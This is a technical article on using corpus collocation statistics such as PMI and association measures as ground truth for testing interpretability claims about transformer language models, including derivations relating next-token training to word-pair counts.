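# Using collocation statistics as ground truth for testing interpretability claims about language models

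## What collocation statistics are, and why interpretability needs an outside check

Collocation statistics measure how strongly words are associated with each other in a corpus, or body of text. For example, English speakers say "strong tea" and hardly ever "powerful tea", although anyone would understand either phrase. Dictionary makers use these statistics to find phrases that deserve an entry. Researchers who look inside a language model and describe what it has learned about words rarely have anything to compare their descriptions with. Counts of word pairs could provide that comparison, because anyone with the text can make them without using the model.

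### Attraction between words

The word "collocation" has two meanings, and Baroni and Evert (2010), in *Collocations & Contingency Tables (Pt. 1)*, attribute many misunderstandings to this overlap. Some linguists mean a phrase that speakers store as a unit, such as "kick the bucket", which they identify by intuition and by tests such as swapping one word for a synonym. In the statistical sense, a collocation is two or more words that occur together more often than their separate frequencies predict. This definition is looser but easier to measure, and it is the only one of the two that gives researchers a number to compare with a model.

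Manning and Schütze (1999), in *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing*, give "broad daylight" and "a stiff breeze" as examples of collocations; people don't say "a stiff wind". They searched the web in March 1998 and found 799 cases of "strong tea" and 17 of "powerful tea". Most of the 17 were in papers by linguists writing about collocations.

Words attract each other for many different reasons. Among the words that turn up near "bucket", Baroni and Evert list "kick" (an idiom, though often meant literally), "Rhino" (Rhino Bucket is a rock band), "spade" (the seaside) and "water" (what people put in buckets). A high score shows that two words attract each other but doesn't show why. A model might reproduce the attraction by storing a fixed phrase or by using something closer to general knowledge about buckets, and the score would look the same either way.

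To compute collocation statistics, researchers first split the text into tokens. In linguistics a token is usually a word, but a language model's tokens are words or pieces of words. Two adjacent tokens form a bigram. Some collocations have other words between their parts, as "knocked" and "door" do in "she knocked on his door", so researchers count every pair within a context window of a few words. In the headline "Stocks crash as rescue plan teeters", a three-word window pairs "stocks" with "crash", "as" and "rescue".

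Raw counts are a poor guide to which word pairs are collocations. Manning and Schütze counted bigrams in four months of the *New York Times* from 1990, roughly 14 million words, and found that the most common was "of the", with 80,871 occurrences. "New York" came fifteenth, behind fourteen pairs of function words. Common words often appear together just because each one is common. A better guide is how far a pair's observed count exceeds its expected count, which is the number of times the pair would occur if its words were independent.

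The contingency table holds what a researcher needs to work this out. It sorts every bigram in the corpus by whether it has the first word, the second word, both or neither. For "new companies" in the newspaper corpus it looks like this:

| | First word is "new" | First word is not "new" |
|---|---|---|
| Second word is "companies" | 8 | 4,667 |
| Second word is not "companies" | 15,820 | 14,287,181 |

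In Manning and Schütze's corpus, "new" occurs 15,828 times and "companies" 4,675 times. Multiplying these counts and dividing by the number of bigrams, about 14.3 million, gives an expected count of 5.2 for "new companies", and the phrase occurs 8 times. Chance could easily produce an excess that small, so Manning and Schütze do not accept the phrase as a collocation. In Baroni and Evert's example from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English, "is to" occurs 260 times, which is the number expected if the words were shuffled at random.

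Two word pairs with the same raw count can differ greatly in how strongly their words are associated. "Time last" and "Ayatollah Ruhollah" each occur 20 times in the newspaper text. The expected count, based on the frequencies of the separate words, is about 16 for "time last" and about 0.00006 for "Ayatollah Ruhollah". An association measure, a formula that turns the four counts into a single score, gives the two pairs very different scores. Pairs easily exceed chance, because language is much more regular than the output of a random word generator. Of the 831 bigrams that occurred exactly 20 times, 824 departed significantly from independence. Researchers therefore use the scores mostly to rank pairs.

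### How text gets into a model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "so long and thanks for", where an illustrative model gives 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats.

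Jurafsky and Martin compare training to a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and hears the right answer after each mistake. The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the training program checks which token really came next. The penalty is the surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make that token slightly more likely in the same context. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. If its weights hold a trace of "strong tea", it is there because "tea" followed "strong" in the text and each occurrence changed the weights slightly, not because anyone entered the pair.

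This describes pretraining, the longest stage of training. Developers usually then train the model on instructions, human preferences and reasoning problems. Because this later training also shapes a finished chatbot, a comparison with the pretraining corpus is cleanest on a model that has only been pretrained.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a few of their parts come up in almost every interpretability claim. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe these parts in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Attention brings in information from earlier positions. It compares the current token with each earlier one, turns the comparisons into weights that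 sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of information from those positions. Feedforward layers (also called MLP layers) sit between the attention steps and process each position separately. At the end, the model multiplies the final list of numbers by an unembedding matrix to produce the logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

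When a model reads "New", the residual stream starts as the embedding of "New" and must end as a vector that gives "York" a high logit. *Bigram Subnetworks* isolated sets of weights, less than 0.2% of a model's parameters, that are necessary and sufficient for basic next-token prediction. These weights lie mostly in the first feedforward layer, and in many cases the stream changes sharply in the first layer from representing the current token to representing the next one. Word-pair statistics therefore seem to be stored in a fairly specific part of the weights, at least for adjacent tokens.

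### Why claims about a model's insides are hard to check

An interpretability claim is a statement about what some part of a model represents or does. It may concern the model's weights or its activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text. For example, someone might claim that a component makes "np" likely after "import numpy as", a common phrase in Python code.

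In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) treat a full interpretation as a small program that people can read. They ask that both the program's outputs and each of its steps match those of the network, since two procedures can give the same answers by different routes. They add that the field's standards for judging interpretations have been ad hoc. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds that methods still use incompatible metrics, and that researchers have not systematically compared many of these methods with simple baselines such as random activations.

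Better habits would fix only part of this, because nobody knows in advance what a trained model contains. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in terms of circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a task. To show that a checking procedure works, researchers have to test whether it can tell true circuits from false ones, but nobody has a list of the true circuits for the models people care about.

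Scores computed inside the model are not a reliable substitute for an outside check. A common way to test a proposed circuit is to replace the signals everywhere else in the network and see whether the behaviour survives. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, point out that the replacement also changes the conditions under which the circuit operates. They compared candidate circuits from four discovery methods on four language tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, a standard version of the test gave the higher score to the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well.

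In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) split a model's weight matrices into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes another, and keep only the pieces that matter for chosen inputs. They first tested this method on a toy network with 100 known mechanisms, one per input. When they targeted three of the inputs, it found exactly three mechanisms. They then moved to a small transformer trained on The Pile, a large public text collection, where, they write, "there is no ground truth to compare against".

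They checked for consistency instead. They ran the method on two prompts together, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", twice from different random starting points (seeds). The two runs largely agreed, most closely on the directions that the pieces read. Full decompositions of the same model had agreed much less across seeds, with average similarities of about 0.5, where 1 means identical directions. They also ran the method on each prompt alone, and 69 of the 77 pieces from the joint run had a strong match in at least one of the single-prompt runs.

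These results show that the method is stable, but not that it is correct, since it could make the same error on every run. Vigouroux and Sharkey have stronger evidence from a larger model. When they swapped the output directions of two pairs of pieces, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", an outcome the method had not optimised for. But the swap supports only the pieces they swapped. It doesn't show what the method missed, and they note that some mechanisms could stay hidden if the network has redundant ones.

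The other usual substitute is a network whose workings are known in advance. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-readable code into a working transformer, so its builder knows what every part does. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, assembled 121 such programs and their transformers. But the compiled networks look little like trained ones. Gupta and colleagues observe that most of their weights are zero and that they never pack several features into the same space, which trained networks are thought to do. Their remedy is a set of 86 transformers, each trained to follow a prescribed circuit, with much more natural-looking weights. These networks were realistic enough to reveal differences between some circuit-finding methods that earlier comparisons had left unclear, though each network performs only one narrow task.

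Instead of building the model by hand, a researcher can tamper with its training data, for instance by planting a shortcut that the model is bound to exploit. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, call the result a "grey box" and a hand-built model a "glass box". In their own version, they trained small networks on artificial languages to perfect accuracy, which a network could reach only by using the grammar. Some explanation methods recovered the grammar under particular settings, but success on these languages did not reliably predict how a method would do on a large model of real English.

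In all of these cases, the known answer comes with an unusual model. Collocation statistics can be used with an ordinary model trained on ordinary text, and they provide a number for every word pair in the corpus. The drawback is that these numbers describe the text rather than the model.

### From text to model to method

Using a statistic computed from text to check a claim about a model depends on two steps. Training carries regularities from the text into the model, and the interpretability method then reads them out. The corpus score is the association of a word pair computed from text, so it describes what went into training. The method score is the method's estimate of that association from inside the model, after both steps.

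Suppose "strong tea" has a high corpus score but a method score near zero. The method may have missed an association that the model learned, or the model may never have learned it, because the pair was too rare or the model too small. In the second case, the method's low score is correct. The two scores cannot show which explanation is right. A behavioural score helps because it does not rely on the interpretability method. It uses the model's outputs to check whether "tea" is more likely after "strong" than elsewhere.

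"Ground truth" can refer to three separate things. Truth about the text is the easiest to get. For example, anyone who counts "new companies" in the same corpus by the same rule will get 8. Truth about the model is whether its weights hold an association and the model uses it. Truth about the method is whether its report matches what the model holds, which may include correctly reporting that a common collocation is missing. Corpus scores are ground truth about the text only. Using them as evidence about the model requires an argument that training should have left that statistic there. Using them as evidence about the method also requires reason to think that training did leave it in this model.

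A match between the scores can also be misleading. If both scores rise with word frequency, they will agree on common words whether or not the method has found any attraction between them. A method could also, in principle, pick up word-pair statistics from the text it runs on rather than from the weights. The decomposition by Vigouroux and Sharkey, for example, runs on samples from the model's training distribution, and many other methods need text to produce activations. One way to check is to run the method on a network with random weights, because any match with the corpus that remains cannot reflect what the model learned.

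## Working out which corpus statistic training should leave in the model

Several formulas can serve as the corpus score for a word pair such as "strong tea", and they often rank the same pairs differently. If a researcher tries them all and reports whichever best matches the model, the match means little. It is better to choose the formula using the training objective. The objective is public, so anyone can derive the logits that minimize it, and those logits are a simple function of the pair counts.

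### A transformer with no layers

The simplest transformer has no attention or feedforward layers, so the current token's embedding goes straight to the unembedding matrix. Because nothing moves information between positions, the prediction depends only on the current token, which makes this a bigram model. The product of the embedding and unembedding matrices is a table with one logit, L(a,b), for each current token a and next token b. Deeper transformers keep this direct path, but their other layers also contribute to the logits.

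Training lowers the average surprisal, also called the cross-entropy. Write P(a) for the share of tokens in the text that are a, and P(b|a) for the conditional probability, the share of a's occurrences that have b next. Write q(b|a) for the probability that the model gives to b after a. Raising L(a,b) slightly changes the average surprisal at the rate

P(a) × [q(b|a) − P(b|a)]

If the model gives b too little probability after a, this rate is negative, so a higher logit means a lower penalty and training raises the logit. If the model gives b too much, training lowers the logit. The adjustment stops when q(b|a) equals P(b|a). Thrampoulidis (2024) reaches the same result in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* by splitting the cross-entropy into the entropy of the text, which no model can reduce, and the gap between the model's probabilities and the text's,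 which is zero only when they are equal.

Because the softmax exponentiates a row of logits and divides by the total, adding the same number to the whole row changes nothing, and the best logits are

L(a,b) = log P(b|a) + c(a)

where c(a) can be any number, as long as it is the same for every next token. To see where association comes in, take pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of a pair's observed count divided by its expected count. It equals log P(b|a) − log P(b). Substituting gives

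L(a,b) = PMI(a,b) + log P(b) + c(a)

A raw logit mixes the attraction between a and b with the frequency of b, and the frequency part is often much larger. In Manning and Schütze's newspaper corpus, "companies" follows 8 of the 15,828 occurrences of "new", which gives a log conditional probability of −7.59 (in natural logarithms). This is the sum of −8.03, the log probability of "companies" in the whole corpus, and 0.44, its PMI with "new".

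Because a logit reflects both a word's overall frequency and its association with the preceding word, ranking words by logit can reverse their order by association. Suppose that "and" follows "strong" 5% of the time and "tea" follows it 1% of the time, while "and" makes up 2.5% of all tokens and "tea" 0.01%. The logit for "and" will be 1.6 higher than that for "tea", but "and" is only twice as common after "strong" as it is overall, while "tea" is a hundred times as common. A researcher who compares the largest logits after "strong" with a list of collocations will find a poor match, even if the model has learned the text perfectly.

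### Taking word frequency out of the logits

One remedy is to count how often b occurs in the text and subtract log P(b) from the logit. *PromptNCE* (2026) uses this subtraction to estimate PMI from a prompted language model's probabilities. It warns that a model's estimate of how common "push" is may not match how often people produce the word in a word-association experiment, so the frequencies have to come from the same source as the pairs.

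Subtracting corpus frequencies has another drawback for an outside check, because it puts those frequencies into the method score. Both scores then depend partly on the same numbers, so they will agree to some extent whatever the model contains. Double centring avoids this. It subtracts from each entry in a table the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds back the mean of the whole table. The researcher does this to the logits and, separately, to the logarithms of the pair counts.

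This invented example has two first words and two second words. The logarithms are to base 2 to keep the numbers round. The logits are the log counts plus 3 in the "strong" row and the log counts minus 2 in the "powerful" row. Adding the same constant to every logit in a row doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

| Pair | Count | Log count | Logit | PMI | Log count or logit, double-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
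| strong tea | 16 | 4 | 7 | 1.26 | 1.5 |
| strong computer | 4 | 2 | 5 | −1.74 | −1.5 |
| powerful tea | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2.50 | −1.5 |
| powerful computer | 32 | 5 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.5 |

For "strong tea", the log count is 4, its row mean 3, its column mean 2.5 and the overall mean 3, which gives 4 − 3 − 2.5 + 3 = 1.5. The same calculation on the logits gives 7 − 6 − 3 + 3.5 = 1.5. The results match exactly because the log counts and the best logits differ only by a constant for each row. Subtracting row means removes anything that depends on the first word alone, such as c(a), and subtracting column means removes anything that depends on the second word alone, such as log P(b). Statisticians call what is left the interaction.

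PMI contains the same interaction, plus row and column averages of its own. Because of these averages, "strong tea" has a higher PMI than "powerful computer" in the table, but the two tie after centring. Centred logits should therefore be compared with centred log counts, or equivalently centred PMI, rather than with raw PMI.

Centring removes a frequency term only if the term is equally strong in every row, and in large models its strength varies. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found a single direction in the unembedding matrix that encodes the logarithm of each token's frequency. They found it in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models by fitting the matrix to token counts, without running the models. Each logit then contains a term close to λ log P(b), where λ depends on the context. λ is high at the start of a passage and falls as the context grows. When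 Liu and colleagues spliced one Wikipedia article into another, λ jumped back up at the join. In Llama-3.1-70B, λ became negative after enough context, so the term lowered the logits of common tokens relative to those of rare ones.

If λ differs between two first words, double centring can leave some of the frequency effect in place. The zero-layer formula, which is exact for a model that sees one token, is a first approximation for a transformer reading a paragraph, and frequency is the part most likely to be inaccurate.

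### Unseen pairs and narrow embeddings

Even the zero-layer model cannot match the formula exactly. Most possible pairs never occur in a given text, and for those pairs the formula gives the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. The softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so no finite weights reach the lowest possible cross-entropy.

Thrampoulidis analysed what gradient descent (repeated small steps that lower the loss) does in this situation, in a model where only the unembedding matrix is trained and the context embeddings stay fixed. If the embeddings have enough dimensions, the difference between the logits of two tokens that occur after a context converges to the logarithm of the ratio of their conditional probabilities, as in the formula. The weights keep growing in a direction that lowers the logits of unseen tokens, so the logit of an unseen pair depends more on how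 long training lasted than on the words.

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) describes the result as a table of logits with two components. A sparse component carries the probabilities of the pairs that occur. The dominant component reflects only which pairs occur. Contexts with the same set of next words end up with similar embeddings, however often each word follows. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) makes the yes-or-no table of which pairs occur the central statistic of its analysis. It also points out that a zero in this table can mean either that the text was too short to contain the pair or that the pair is impossible.

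A plain record of which pairs occur is a serious alternative to any graded measure of association, because a method could agree well with PMI over the whole vocabulary just by separating pairs that occur from pairs that don't. A researcher can rule this out by computing the agreement on seen pairs only. Double centring also needs care, since one unseen pair makes the mean of its row infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding a small number to every count or by working with blocks of words in which every pair occurs.

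The other obstacle is embedding width. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, but each token's embedding may have only a few thousand numbers. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) describes this limit in terms of rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to build all the rows of a table. The rank of the logit table cannot exceed the embedding width. If the text's own table has a much higher rank, the model must get some contexts wrong.

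A narrow embedding may limit a model less than it seems to. According to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), an embedding with just two dimensions lets a model identify the most likely next token in every context and give its probability to any desired precision. A narrow model can therefore be right about the most likely token in each context and wrong about the less likely ones. It will also tend to be wrong about rare pairs, because a small error in a logit raises the training loss roughly in proportion to how often the pair occurs. This is a problem for anyone using PMI, which gives its highest scores to pairs like "Ayatollah Ruhollah" that occur only a handful of times.

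### Why word2vec gives PMI and next-token training does not

Many researchers expect to find PMI in language models because of a well-known result about word2vec, an older program that learns a vector for each word. Levy and Goldberg (2014) derived it for skip-gram with negative sampling, the program's most popular training method, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*.

The program takes each pair of nearby words in the text and also makes k false pairs, replacing one of the words with a random word each time. It draws the random words according to their frequency. It then learns to tell true pairs from false ones, using only the dot product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries), one for the word and one for its neighbour. The program does this best when the dot product equals the logarithm of the odds that the pair is true. True copies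 of a pair turn up as many times as its observed count. False copies turn up k times its expected count, because drawing words at random by frequency is exactly what independence means. The odds are therefore the observed count divided by k times the expected count, and

dot product = PMI − log k

The frequency of the second word cancels out because it affects true and false pairs alike. Next-token training has no false pairs drawn by frequency, so log P(b) stays in the logits. Levy and Goldberg give a similar contrast by showing that noise-contrastive estimation, a closely related way of training word vectors, leads to a log conditional probability minus log k. Vectors trained on the same text can therefore approximate different statistics, depending only on the training objective.

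The standard word2vec program doesn't give pure PMI either, because it draws its random words in proportion to their counts raised to the power 3/4, which makes rare words a little more likely. With this small change, the same algebra leaves a quarter of log P(b) in the dot product.

The result also assumes vectors long enough to fit every pair independently. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With k = 1, the training objective ended 31.4% away from its best possible value when vectors had 100 numbers, and 7.4% away when they had 1,000. A table of PMI values with negatives set to zero came within 0.0001% of the best value. PMI is still close enough to what such programs learn that *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) uses it to analyse the shapes that word representations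 form.

### What the first steps of training put into a transformer

The zero-layer formula describes the end of training for a model that can learn only bigrams. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what the first steps of training put into the weights of a transformer with attention.

Im and colleagues use a transformer with attention layers, a residual stream and information about relative position, but no feedforward layers. It represents each token by a vector with one entry per vocabulary item, so the main weight matrices are tables of tokens by tokens. This makes them easy to compare with corpus counts and avoids the limit on rank. All weights start at zero or very close to it. Im and colleagues expanded the gradient, the change in the loss for a small change in each weight, and kept only the largest term. They found that the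 weights early in training are combinations of three statistics, which they call mappings.

The bigram mapping scores how often one token comes directly after another. The interchangeability mapping gives two tokens a high score if similar tokens come before them, as with "car" and "truck", which can both follow "red". The context mapping scores how often one token appears anywhere before another in the text, as "pond" might before "fish". This statistic resembles a collocation count with a window, except that the window covers all the preceding text instead of a few words.

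Each kind of weight has its own combination. In the table below, s is the number of training steps and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The right-hand column comes from an experiment in the appendix, in which Im and colleagues removed the predicted component from one trained matrix at a time. The intact model's loss was 5.349.

| Weights | What they do | Predicted statistic | Approximate growth | Loss after removal |
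|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | turns the final vector into logits | bigram mapping | sη | 8.287 |
| Value matrices | set what attention passes on from an earlier token | context and bigram mappings | (sη)²/2 | 6.192 to 6.526 |
| Query-key matrices | set how much attention an earlier token gets | interchangeability and context mappings, matched to the tokens that came next | (sη)⁴/8 | 5.350 to 5.361 |

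The weights for relative position are built the same way as the query-key matrices, with distances in place of tokens. The growth rates differ because gradients reach the value matrices only through the output matrix, which starts at zero. So the output matrix changes at the first step, the value matrices start to change at the second, and the query-key matrices at the third. Because of this order, bigram statistics appear first, whatever the text is about.

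### The bigram term does not measure attraction

The exact formula for the bigram mapping is

P(a,b) − P(a)/V

where P(a,b) is the share of all pairs that consist of a followed by b, and V is the vocabulary size. The rate from the zero-layer derivation explains where it comes from. Training pushes L(a,b) up in proportion to P(a) × [P(b|a) − q(b|a)]. A model with all its weights at zero gives every token the same probability, 1/V. Put 1/V in place of q(b|a) and the result is the bigram mapping.

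The bigram mapping's baseline is a uniform next token, whereas collocation measures use independence and would subtract P(a)P(b). The difference is large for common words. If a and b are independent, the bigram mapping gives them P(a) × [P(b) − 1/V], which is positive whenever b is more common than the average token. For example, "is to" occurs in the Brown corpus exactly as often as chance predicts, so its PMI is zero, but its bigram score would still be well above zero because "to" is so common.

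For a fixed first word a, P(a) is constant, so the bigram mapping ranks next words by conditional probability, as do the optimal logits of the zero-layer model. Neither ranks them by PMI. The two differ across first words because the bigram mapping multiplies each row by P(a), which gives common first words much larger scores. Double centring doesn't turn the bigram mapping into a measure of attraction, because word frequencies enter it as products and subtracting means removes only additive terms.

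The statistic to compare with a transformer's early output weights is therefore this difference of probabilities, not PMI. A good match would show that the weights contain next-token statistics, but not that they contain collocations, because frequent pairs like "of the" dominate the score.

### How well the prediction matches trained models

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer version of their transformer on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English, using only the 3,000 most common words. They compared the predicted and learned weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. At a learning rate of 0.005, the lowest values during training were 0.9985 for the output matrix, 0.9992 for the value matrices and 0.9995 for the query-key matrices. The results were nearly the same with a vocabulary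 of 10,000 word pieces.

These cosines are remarkably high, and they go well beyond what the theorem guarantees. With three layers, texts of 200 tokens and this learning rate, the proof covers only about the first five of the experiment's roughly 3,200 steps. But small steps keep a model close to its starting point, where the prediction should be most accurate. At a learning rate ten times higher, the cosines were still at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for a uniform guess among 3,000 words, to 5.35.

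Im and colleagues compare the weights only with their own predicted terms, so the cosines don't show that this statistic fits better than others. They do not report how well PMI, plain conditional probability, or a table built only from single-word frequencies would fit. The last comparison would be the most revealing. That table, P(a) × [P(b) − 1/V], is what the bigram mapping would be if all words were independent. Very common words dominate both the table and the mapping, so the table might reach a high cosine too.

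The removal experiment is stronger evidence in one respect, since it tests whether the model uses the component. Removing the bigram component from the output matrix raised the loss to 8.287, which is higher than the loss of a uniform guess. But a component with a cosine above 0.7 makes up a large part of the matrix, and Im and colleagues did not remove a different component of equal size for comparison. A close match alone does not show that the model relies on a corpus statistic. The query-key matrices also had cosines above 0.7, but the model hardly depended on the predicted component at that stage, and removing it raised the loss by at most 0.012. Im and colleagues expected this because attention weights grow slowly at first.

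Their other test used Pythia-1.4B, one of a family of open models with public snapshots from throughout training. Pythia has feedforward layers and ordinary embeddings, so its weights are not token-by-token tables. Im and colleagues fed it one token at a time, recorded each layer's output, and computed the similarity between the outputs for every pair of tokens. They compared these similarities with those predicted from 100,000 samples of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Early in training, the agreement was very strong in every layer. Attention weights gave a similar result except in the first layer. Later in training, the model drifted away from the prediction, starting with the earlier layers. The results were much the same with samples from FineWeb, another collection of web text.

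This test is less direct than the one on TinyStories because it compares patterns of similarity between tokens instead of the weights themselves. The prediction for the layer outputs also combines the context and bigram mappings, so a strong match early on doesn't show how well the bigram mapping would do alone.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found a similar drift in what Pythia models predict. They compared the models' next-token probabilities with single-token frequencies from a set of Wikipedia articles. The match was closest at step 256 of 143,000 for the 410-million-parameter model and at step 128 for the 1-billion-parameter model. The models' predictions then moved away from these frequencies, and later from two-token and three-token statistics as well. But a linear probe, a simple formula fitted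 to a model's activations, could still recover single-token frequencies long after the predictions had stopped matching them.

Wang and colleagues also compared log conditional probability with PMI. For each statistic, they tested whether the gradient of the next-token loss aligned more with the directions the probe used than with those of a control probe fitted to random labels. From step 64 onwards, it did so in 92% of layer and snapshot combinations for log conditional probability and 85% for PMI in the larger model, and in 90% and 72% in the smaller one. The figure for log conditional probability was higher in both models, as the zero-layer derivation would lead one to expect. This is weak support, because the two statistics overlap heavily and, as Wang and colleagues stress, alignment with the gradient does not show that a model uses a statistic.

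## Counting word pairs and choosing an association measure

In a bigram model, the best logits depend only on how often each token follows every other token, so any corpus score begins with a count of pairs. The researcher must decide which text to count, what to treat as a word, how far apart two words may be, and whether their order matters. These decisions can change a score as much as the choice of formula.

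### Which text to count

The obvious place to count word pairs is the model's training data. Few companies publish this data, but some research groups do. EleutherAI, a non-profit, trained the Pythia models on The Pile, and the Allen Institute for AI trained its first OLMo models on a public collection called Dolma. EleutherAI also published the order of Pythia's training data, so a researcher can count only the pairs that appeared before a particular snapshot of the model was saved.

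Counting every pair in hundreds of billions of tokens takes a lot of computing. Infini-gram, a search tool that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, counts only the phrases a user looks up. It keeps a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the text, sorted by the tokens that start there. All occurrences of "strong tea" are next to each other in this list, so the program finds the first and the last and gets an exact count by subtraction. Its public indexes cover The Pile and Dolma, but most of them use the Llama 2 tokenizer, which splits text differently from the tokenizers of Pythia and OLMo.

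If the training text is secret, a researcher has to count a substitute, such as Wikipedia or a sample of web pages. Strong associations between common words can survive the change quite well. In Church and Hanks (1990), *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, the PMI of "set off" is 6.1 bits in a balanced, mainly British corpus of 7.3 million words and 6.2 in 44 million words of American news from the Associated Press. (Bits mean that the logarithm is to base 2, so each extra bit doubles the ratio of observed to expected count.)

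Rarer pairs may be missing from the substitute corpus. Köhler, Middell and Geyken (2025), in *Choosing Suitable Text Corpora for Identifying Collocations*, searched several corpora for the collocations listed in the DWDS, a large German dictionary. They found 23% in 88 million tokens of best-selling books, 62% in the 1.3 billion tokens of German Wikipedia, 77% in 5.0 billion tokens of web pages and 85% in 5.7 billion tokens of newspapers. A pair that never occurs in the substitute corpus has a PMI of minus infinity there, even if it occurs a thousand times in the model's training data.

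The newspapers' lead over the web pages is partly circular. The dictionary's editors choose collocations using a program that searches this same newspaper collection, so the collection was likely to contain what they chose. An interpretability researcher can make the same mistake by picking test pairs from one corpus and then concluding that this corpus matches the model best.

### What to treat as a word

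Linguists often merge the forms of a word, so that "drink", "drinks" and "drank" share one count. A language model has no such merging built in, and merging can change association scores a lot. In 15 million words of Associated Press text from 1987, "honorary" occurs shortly before "doctor" 12 times, and the pair has a PMI of 11.3 bits. "Doctor" occurs 621 times in that text and "doctors" 1,105 times, so merging the two forms would lower the PMI to 9.9 bits if "honorary" never occurs before "doctors".

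Splitting a word by part of speech is sometimes more useful than merging its forms. Church and Hanks used a program to label each word's part of speech, which separated the preposition "to" from the "to" before an infinitive. They found 768 verbs strongly associated with the preposition, such as "alluding", and 551 with the infinitive marker, such as "trying". A language model starts from the same embedding for both uses of "to", so a score for the preposition alone doesn't match any embedding in the table well.

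Counting the model's own tokens removes these mismatches, but tokenizers cut rare words into pieces that almost always follow each other. Because these pieces are also rare, fragments of names fill the top of a PMI list. Most tokenizers also treat "tea" with a space before it, "tea" without one and "Tea" as three unrelated tokens. The simplest way to test a claim about collocations is to use only words that are single tokens and count them in exactly the form the model receives.

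### How far apart, and in what order

The next choice is whether to count only adjacent pairs or all pairs within a window of several words. In the 1988 Associated Press text, whenever "bread" and "butter" occur within five words of each other, they are exactly two words apart, because the phrase is "bread and butter". A count of adjacent pairs misses this phrase. "Man" and "woman" are also associated, but the distance between them varies a lot. Church and Hanks conclude that small windows find fixed phrases and large ones find words with related meanings, and they use five words as a compromise.

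Counting word pairs within a window inflates the PMI unless the formula corrects for the window's size. In a five-word window, the second word can appear in any of four positions after the first, so even unrelated words form about four times as many pairs as they would if only adjacent words counted. Dividing the pair count by four corrects for this and lowers the PMI by 2 bits. For "doctor" followed by "with", the score falls from 0.96 to −1.04, which changes it from weak attraction to weak repulsion.

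A researcher can also count pairs by grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, instead of by distance. Church and Hanks describe a count of this kind by their colleague Donald Hindle, who ran a parser over the news text. In the parsed text, "drink" and "beer" had a PMI of 9.9 bits. Parsing gives cleaner lists of collocations, but it also makes the scores depend on a theory of grammar. If an interpretability method then finds the same pairs, its results agree with the parser's analysis as well as with the text.

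Order matters because people rarely use two words equally often in both orders. In the 1988 text, "doctors" comes before "nurses" 99 times and after it 10 times, and "bread" comes before "butter" 15 times and after it once. An unordered count adds the two numbers together. A model that predicts the next token learns something different from each order, so ordered counts of adjacent tokens are its natural match. Counts from a wide window are closer to the context mapping that Im and colleagues found in attention weights early in training.

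Most studies also exclude pairs below a minimum count. Church and Hanks ignore pairs that occur five times or fewer, a threshold they call "simple but arbitrary", because PMI is unstable when counts are small. Such a threshold removes most of the distinct pairs in a corpus. In a Czech corpus of 1.5 million words, Pecina and Schlesinger (2006), in *Combining Association Measures for Collocation Extraction*, found 635,952 different pairs of grammatically related words, of which only 26,450 occurred more than five times.

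### The formulas

The association measures below use the pair's observed count O, its expected count E, the counts f(a) and f(b) of its first and second words, and the number N of pairs in the corpus.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| PMI | log₂(O / E) | How many times more common is the pair than chance predicts? |
| t-score | (O − E) / √O | How large is the excess, compared with the random variation expected in a count of size O? |
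| z-score | (O − E) / √E | How large is the excess, compared with the random variation expected if the words were independent? |
| Chi-squared | sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over the four cells | How far is the whole contingency table from independence? |
| G² | 2 × sum of observed × ln(observed / expected) over the four cells | How much better do the counts fit if the words are allowed to depend on each other? |
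| Dice | 2O / (f(a) + f(b)) | How much of the two words' use is in this pair? |
| logDice | 14 + log₂(Dice) | The same, on a scale with a maximum of 14 |
| Conditional probability | O / f(a) | How often does b follow a? |
| Delta P | O / f(a) − (f(b) − O) / (N − f(a)) | How much more often does b follow a than it follows other words? |

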